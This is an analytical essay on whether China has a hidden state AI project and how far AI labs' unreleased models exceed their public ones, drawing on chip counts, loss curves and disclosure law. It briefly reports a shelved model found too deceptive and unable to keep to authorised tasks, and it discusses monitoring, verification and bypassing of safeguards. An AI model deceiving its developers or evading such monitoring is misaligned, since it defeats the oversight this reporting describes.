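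Hidden supplies of parts would also help Huawei only so much. The company is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculated that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China will make in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

### How far behind the released models are

A company's models can also show how much compute it has, and outsiders can test many Chinese models directly. The best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on a general index and found the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

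The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It later grew to 93 days although neither model had changed, because a lag measured this way grows by one day each day until the next release. Customers could use Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, before its weights came out, so both numbers slightly overstate how far Moonshot was behind the frontier.

Estimates of the lag depend on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. On cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months on hacking tasks in July, and its December report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that this had broadly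 held. *How far behind are open models?* found lags of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Liang's own estimates in the transcript were vaguer and mostly longer, from six months to two years. He said DeepSeek had got that close with a twentieth of the Americans' compute.

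All these lags compare released models. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones, and this is true on both sides:

**real lag = lag between released models + time Americans hold models back − time Chinese companies hold models back**

If released Chinese models trail released American ones by three months, and American companies keep a model for three months before release while Chinese companies keep one for a month, the real lag is five months. For China to be ahead, its companies would have to hold models back more than three months longer than American companies do. They have little commercial reason to, since a company that trails its rivals attracts customers and investors by showing its best work. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would probably release its strongest models openly too, and that it serves its own users the same versions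 it gives away. A state laboratory with no customers would not have this reason to publish, and the benchmarks don't measure what it could do.

### Who says there is a secret state project

Some people think China already runs a centralised project for advanced AI, and others think it soon will. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the US start a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. One of its members told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that forecasters published in April 2025, Chinese leaders nationalise AI research in 2026 and gather the leading companies' chips and researchers beside a nuclear power station. *AI 2027* is presented as a forecast and does not claim to have found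 such a plan.

People who believe China has a secret state AI project can point to public documents. In 2017 the Chinese government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo to use the "whole-of-nation system" for AI, a phrase that recalls the mobilisation behind China's nuclear weapons. The government has also coordinated data centres for years through its East Data, West Computing programme. Hanso (2025) reports that in 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres, 633 large data centres and 60 centres for AI computing.

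These documents show that the state wants to lead in AI and spends heavily on infrastructure. They are little evidence for or against a secret laboratory, since a government would probably publish much the same plans either way. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge University, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence and that American talk of a race could help start one. China's main AI policy that year aimed to spread the technology through the economy.

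Liang's remarks also count against a centralised project. In *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), extracts published by the Chinese business news site Jiemian (界面新闻), he says that the government will not give DeepSeek any money, and complains that the United States concentrates its resources in about three companies while China spreads them over too many. A state that was gathering its chips in one place would probably have included its best-known AI company. But Liang might not know about a military project, and things may have changed since May. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined the company's latest round. That gives the state more influence over DeepSeek, but buying shares alongside private investors is not nationalisation.

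China does run some secret technology projects. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype of the machine used to print the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and former ASML engineers worked at the laboratory, some under false names. The prototype could produce the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The report gives good reason to think that China would organise a secret national project. It is much weaker evidence that there is one for AI models, because China cannot buy the chip machines, whereas its private companies already build good models.

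### What a secret project would leave behind

Analysts can estimate the size of a large AI project from its electricity use, much as Inlow estimated the size of the Soviet missile force from its construction workers. Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each with their share of the servers and networking. A project with 100,000 of these chips would need about 140 megawatts. That is close to what Horinger uses, a site Epoch's analysts studied with pictures that anyone can buy.

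Outside analysts could see a data centre's cooling towers but not the purpose of the work inside, as with Soviet vaccine plants. China has hundreds of large data centres, so finding one more would be very weak evidence of a secret project. A state would not need to hide the building if it could put the project inside a company's ordinary data centre.

Size is more informative, because a project meant to overtake the Americans through sheer computing power would need far more than 100,000 chips. Matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs and two gigawatts of power. Huawei had sold only about 907,000 of these chips by March 2026, including those at Horinger and other known sites. If the sales estimate is even roughly right, there were too few chips for such a project, hidden or not. Newer and smuggled chips loosen this limit somewhat, but diverting a million chips from Chinese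 companies would cause a visible shortage.

A more modest project is feasible. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips, and Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion at a time, which cuts the computation about 33-fold. Kimi K3, a stronger model, would have taken about twice as much computation to train as LongCat. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips could do the final training run in about 49 days (range 33 to 146). With experiments included, 50,000 to 100,000 chips would be enough if the project had them for much of a year. So China could secretly train a model like those its companies publish, though it would gain little by hiding it.

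To get ahead, a project of that size would need better methods, which leave few traces. Suppose a Chinese team found a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the computing. It would need 10,000 chips and 14 megawatts, which one ordinary commercial building can supply. Unlike GCHQ's mathematicians, however, AI researchers usually have to test an idea at increasing scale before they can trust it, so they need computing power as well as secrecy. Laboratories elsewhere may also find the same idea, or learn it from people who change jobs.

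A developer can also save computing power through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. This leaves almost no trace in China, but the owner of the stronger model can see the questions sent to it. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation can help a developer catch up with less computing power, but it is a poor way to take the lead, because a developer that has caught up has no stronger model to copy.

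A state could also scatter the chips. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each would attract less attention than one with 100,000. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, by the data centre company Introl, describes a Chinese network that links computing centres in 40 cities and is said to reach 98% of the efficiency of a single site. That figure comes from a vendor's blog and may not apply to training one large model, the hardest kind of work, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Cunningham points out that a single slow machine can delay thousands of others. Scattered sites are better suited to running many separate experiments. Chips rented abroad leave no detectable sign in China, but their owner has a bill, a customer's name (perhaps a false one) and a record of the electricity used.

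A secret project may be easier to detect from its researchers than from its buildings. If leading researchers stopped publishing and stopped changing jobs at the same time, analysts could infer a secret project, as Georgy Flyorov did in 1942 from the silence of American physicists. Chinese companies still publish detailed papers, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still release their models. If only a few researchers went quiet, that would be weaker evidence, since American companies have also stopped publishing much of their work for commercial reasons. Leaks are unlikely to settle the matter quickly. Under the leak model, whose rate is very uncertain, 5,000 people who knew the secret would have only about a 6% chance of exposing it within three years.

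Events in 2027 may provide a better test. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in November 2026 Washington and the American AI companies tried to cut off smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation all at once. Parekh expects the American lead, now between three and six months, to grow to nine. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure. If Chinese models keep pace anyway, analysts should first check that the restrictions worked, because leaky controls would produce the same result. If the restrictions did work, analysts should raise their estimates of hidden chips or unpublished methods.

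### Detecting a covert data centre

Governments would need to find hidden data centres if they ever agreed to limit AI development. In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six largely independent ways for states to check compliance with such an agreement. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The researchers assumed that inspectors would oversee work on thousands of advanced chips. They concluded that these approaches could eventually give states confidence in one another's compliance, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the devices.

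Independent detection methods are valuable because a state hiding a project has to evade all of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a project with 100,000 chips on one site has a 60% chance of being noticed through satellite images and power use, a 40% chance through purchases, and a 30% chance through defectors or spies. The chance of escaping all three is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 17%. An analyst who initially gave the project a 10% chance of existing and then found nothing should lower that estimate to about 2%. If the state instead scattered the chips and rented some of them, the chances of detection might be 5%, 20% and 30%. The project would then have a 53% chance of escaping notice, and an analyst who found nothing should lower the estimate only to about 6%.

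These chances are probably not fully independent, because a state that is good at hiding purchases is likely to be good at watching its staff too. Timing also matters. If the final training run takes 49 days, an inspector who finds the site a year later will arrive after the model has been trained.

Location checks could help detect hidden chips. A trusted server sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a ten-millisecond round trip proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. A smuggler would not install it, and Huawei's chips are outside any American scheme. But if the seller made it compulsory, the seller would at least know which customer to ask when a chip stopped replying.

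Satellites help less as the limit on cluster size gets smaller. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size draws roughly 20 kilowatts and fits in a cupboard. To enforce the limit, inspectors would have to track chips from the factory and account for the millions that companies have already sold.

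## What AI companies can do that they have not released

How far China trails the United States in AI depends partly on how long American companies wait to release their models. Every model they sell was an internal model first, so stronger unreleased models sometimes exist, but people disagree about how much stronger they are.

### Why a model can stay inside a company

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word fragment in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as coding and mathematics, and the developer rewards good results. Staff then test the model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards. The process takes months, and staff can start using the model before the process ends.

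Companies keep some models internal for longer because they are expensive to run or because rivals could copy them by distillation. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes a researcher who expected companies to train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Others pointed to pressures to release models, including the need to earn money and a culture of boasting.

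Three cases from 2026 illustrate different reasons for the gap between what AI companies can do and what they have released. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. The public learned of the result before it could use the model.

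In September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. It was too deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision probably did not hide much capability for long.

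Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. It has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

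Delaying pretraining narrows the gap between what a company has and what it has released because it slows internal progress, while pausing releases widens the gap because it holds back only what the public can use. The 14-day wait is short compared with either delay.

### How long companies have held models back

| Model | Counting from | Counting to | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
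| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training | Release, June 2024 | 2–5 months |
| OpenAI's o1 | First press reports, November 2023 | Preview release, September 2024 | 10 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal deployment | Publication of test results, 2026 | 1 month |
| Anthropic's August 2026 internal model | August 2026 | Still unreleased on 4 December | At least 3 months |

The figures for GPT-4, o1 and Mythos Preview come from Buck's essay *How useful is the information you get*, on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Sonnet figure relies on Amodei's January 2025 remark that the company had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier. If he meant the October 2024 version, the gap was 6 to 9 months.

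The rows do not measure quite the same thing. The one-month gap for Mythos Preview runs until outsiders could read its scores, not until they could use it. The gap for o1 is counted from a leak, so the true gap was longer. Like the table of cryptographic leads, this one leaves out secrets that nobody outside has heard of.

Buck thinks competition has shortened the gap, because no company can now hold back a leading model for seven months without losing ground to rivals. He guesses that a well-connected outsider who joined a frontier company would learn about as much as from seeing 2.5 months into the future. The median guess among staff he asked was similar. But he expects the gap to grow again if one company's models speed up its research so much that it feels safely ahead.

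A company has a good reason to use its best model internally before selling it. According to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was in wide internal use late in its development and made staff four times as productive on average. The average is self-reported, but if the true figure is even half that, a few months of exclusive use would be a considerable advantage.

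### The Q* rumour

Reuters reported on 22 November 2023 that OpenAI had a secret project called Q*. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, days earlier and then agreed to reinstate him. Reuters's sources said OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. Some at the company thought Q* might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence. It could reportedly solve certain mathematical problems with vast computing resources, though only at the level of schoolchildren. Reuters said it could not verify these abilities.

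On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model like DeepSeek's later R1. Reuters had reported that July that a reasoning project called Strawberry had previously been known as Q*. That report is the main public link between the Q* rumour and o1.

| What the reports of 2023 said | What happened |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had a new method | Right |
| It was good at mathematics | Right. OpenAI said that o1 solved 83% of problems on an olympiad qualifying exam, against 13% for its earlier model GPT-4o |
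| It needed vast computing resources | Partly right. o1 uses more computation on each answer |
| It might be a breakthrough towards general intelligence | Partly right. Other companies adopted the approach, but o1 was not generally intelligent |
| It could threaten humanity | Wrong about o1, which OpenAI rated a "medium" risk |
| The letter helped to cause Altman's dismissal | Probably wrong. OpenAI said that an outside law firm's review had found no concern about safety or the pace of development behind it |

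The sources were right that the project existed and roughly right about what it did, but wrong about what would follow, at least for the model they were describing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the preview 135 on an index that combines many tests. A month earlier, GPT-4o had scored 129, and the best model from any company had scored 132. The full version of o1 reached 142 that December. This was a real advance, but it did not put OpenAI out of reach. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139 in January 2025, passing the preview four months after its release.

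People remember the Q* rumour, as they remember MKUltra, because part of it proved true. Other rumours came to nothing. In September 2023, Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence internally, then added that he was joking.

### What the loss curves reveal

In late 2026 the two leading companies published figures on models they had not released. OpenAI's came first, on 22 November, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss.

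OpenAI measures its models' loss on its own unpublished code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

Pretraining loss has recently fallen much faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits lines to OpenAI's published points for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A company that holds a model back for three months would hide a drop of 0.0055 at the old rate and 0.039 at the new one. At the old rate, a drop of 0.039 would have taken 21 months.

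That comparison exaggerates the change in capability. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved greatly through later training. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the sudden bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it tested on only a small amount of text.

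On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). It includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, on the company's index of general capability, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each company tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of the two curves but cannot tell from them which company is ahead.

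Pachocki had proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but raised three objections to loss. It misses what reinforcement learning adds. A company can shift the number by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. And a cap on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous. The examples in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, bear out the first objection:

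| Model | Loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet likewise had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic chose these examples and compiled the index. It also had some reason to find fault, because a cap would apply to it too. But Epoch AI's separate index gives similar scores, with o1 at 142, o3 at 147 and GPT-4.5 at 137.

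Loss figures can understate hidden capability. Someone who had seen only OpenAI's loss figures in 2024 would have concluded that o1 was no better than GPT-4o. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates the size of this gap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models. If it does, about half of their progress would not appear in a loss curve.

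### Which evidence deserves most weight

Outsiders can learn about internal models in several ways besides loss curves, ranked here by how much each can establish about what a model can do.

| Evidence | Why it might overstate | Why it might understate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mathematical results that anyone can check | The company publishes successes and omits failures | It may withhold results that help rivals or attackers |
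| 2. Tests by outside evaluators | Alarming results bring attention and funding | Testers have little time and depend on companies for access |
| 3. System cards | High scores attract customers | Low scores on dangerous abilities make release easier |
| 4. Securities filings | The company wants to sell shares | It wants to protect trade secrets |
| 5. Statements by departing staff | They want to justify leaving, or to be heard | Confidentiality agreements, and shares they still own |
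| 6. Executives' remarks | They are courting investors and customers | They want to avoid regulation |

A correct proof is the best evidence because its value does not depend on who produced it. The unit distance result showed that OpenAI had a model that could solve a famous problem at least once. It did not show how many other problems the model had failed to solve, or how much computing the attempt needed. Readers also had to rely on OpenAI's account of which model it had used and how much people had helped.

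Outside evaluators can test unreleased models and record their failures as well as their successes. *How good is Mythos?* reports that, in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in at least one of ten attempts. Anthropic had not released the model to the public, so the tests gave direct evidence from a government body about a hidden capability.

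In December the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no defenders, and a set-up error had given the models extra access. Customers get the same models with the safeguards on. A company's staff may therefore be able to do things with a released model that its customers cannot, even if the company has no newer model in reserve.

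*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes from tests of public models that the best models are becoming harder to assess. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer measure how much stronger it is than the previous model.

A system card is the developer's own report on a model's tests and risks. It usually covers more than an outside test does, but outsiders cannot repeat its tests until they can use the model. *Over eight months of progress in two* inferred from Anthropic's own scores for Mythos Preview that the company had made about half a year's normal progress in two months. That inference depends on the scores being accurate, and a company that exaggerates its scores risks exposure only if it later releases the model.

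Securities filings rank below system cards as evidence because they contain less about what models can do, even though the legal penalties for lying in them are heavier. Anthropic stated in an October filing, according to Infobae, that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. But in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company estimated that Claude led only 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Both figures can be true, because writing code is a different job from deciding what to build. The 26% estimate also relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. A reader who saw only the 90% figure would overestimate how far the company had automated its research.

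People who resign can reveal things a company would prefer to hide, but they seldom know everything. Buck thinks a technical employee knows more than half of what a chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't, though mostly about one company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September, warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken". These are serious complaints about conduct, but they are not evidence of any particular secret model.

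Executives know the most about what their companies have not released, but they also have the most to gain from what they say. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for slower progress in September, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown might suit a company that is already ahead. An executive's remark deserves more weight when making it hurts the company. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stood, though a steeply improving curve may also impress investors. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", but outsiders could not see the pause, so they could not confirm that it hurt the company.

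### What the law makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, comes closest to covering internal models. It requires large developers to assess the risk of a catastrophe from their internal use of frontier models, and to send a summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services about every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests. Developers don't have to publish a report on a new model until they make it available to others.

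The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to 机器之心, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, often far fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run, so some of these models may still qualify. But if developers keep finding ways to train strong models with less computing, more of their best models will fall below the threshold. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies another weakness, the vague boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment". A company could use a model every day to write its software and still describe the work as research.

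Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The code asks signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model that describes how they have used it, including to build or test other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the code specifies what information about internal use a company should disclose or make public.

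The US government relies on an arrangement whose details it has not published. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the strongest models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any intention to license them. The same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A Lawfare analysis called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

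Officials may therefore know much more about unreleased models than the public does, and the companies told them first about the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December. But the framework counts its 30 days back from a release date, so it might not give officials access to models that are never released, which stay hidden longest.

Outsiders working inside the companies could fill some of these gaps. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators access like that of employees, and compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators place inside banks. The first of them had started work by November. They should be much more likely to notice a powerful internal model than anyone who studies public releases, but they would still depend on the company's cooperation unless a law guaranteed their access.

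### Arguments for secrecy and for disclosure

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some models and information. A model that can break into networks would help criminals as well as defenders, so delaying its release gives defenders time to repair their systems. Charnock and colleagues add that a description of a company's safeguards could help an attacker or a badly behaved model bypass them. News that one company had moved much of its computing to internal research might also push its rivals to do the same.

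The main argument for disclosure is that internal models shape everything released later. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* argues that public scrutiny often leads companies to fix faults in released models, but outsiders cannot complain about models they have never seen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies might run internal models with fewer safety constraints, and says it is unclear whether they test them as thoroughly. Its discussion is openly speculative because outsiders had little information. But David Rein of METR has since spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company.

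There is a strong case for keeping a model's weights, training methods and safeguard details secret, but a weaker one for hiding that the model exists and how much better it is than the last one. OpenAI and Anthropic both published that information in late 2026 without explaining how to build the models.

Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish scores on a few standard tests after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, and give more sensitive details to regulators in confidence. The 90-day reports would add little if companies released every model within three months, because customers could soon test the models themselves. The reports would be most useful for a model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released about seven months after pretraining, or for one that a company never intends to sell.
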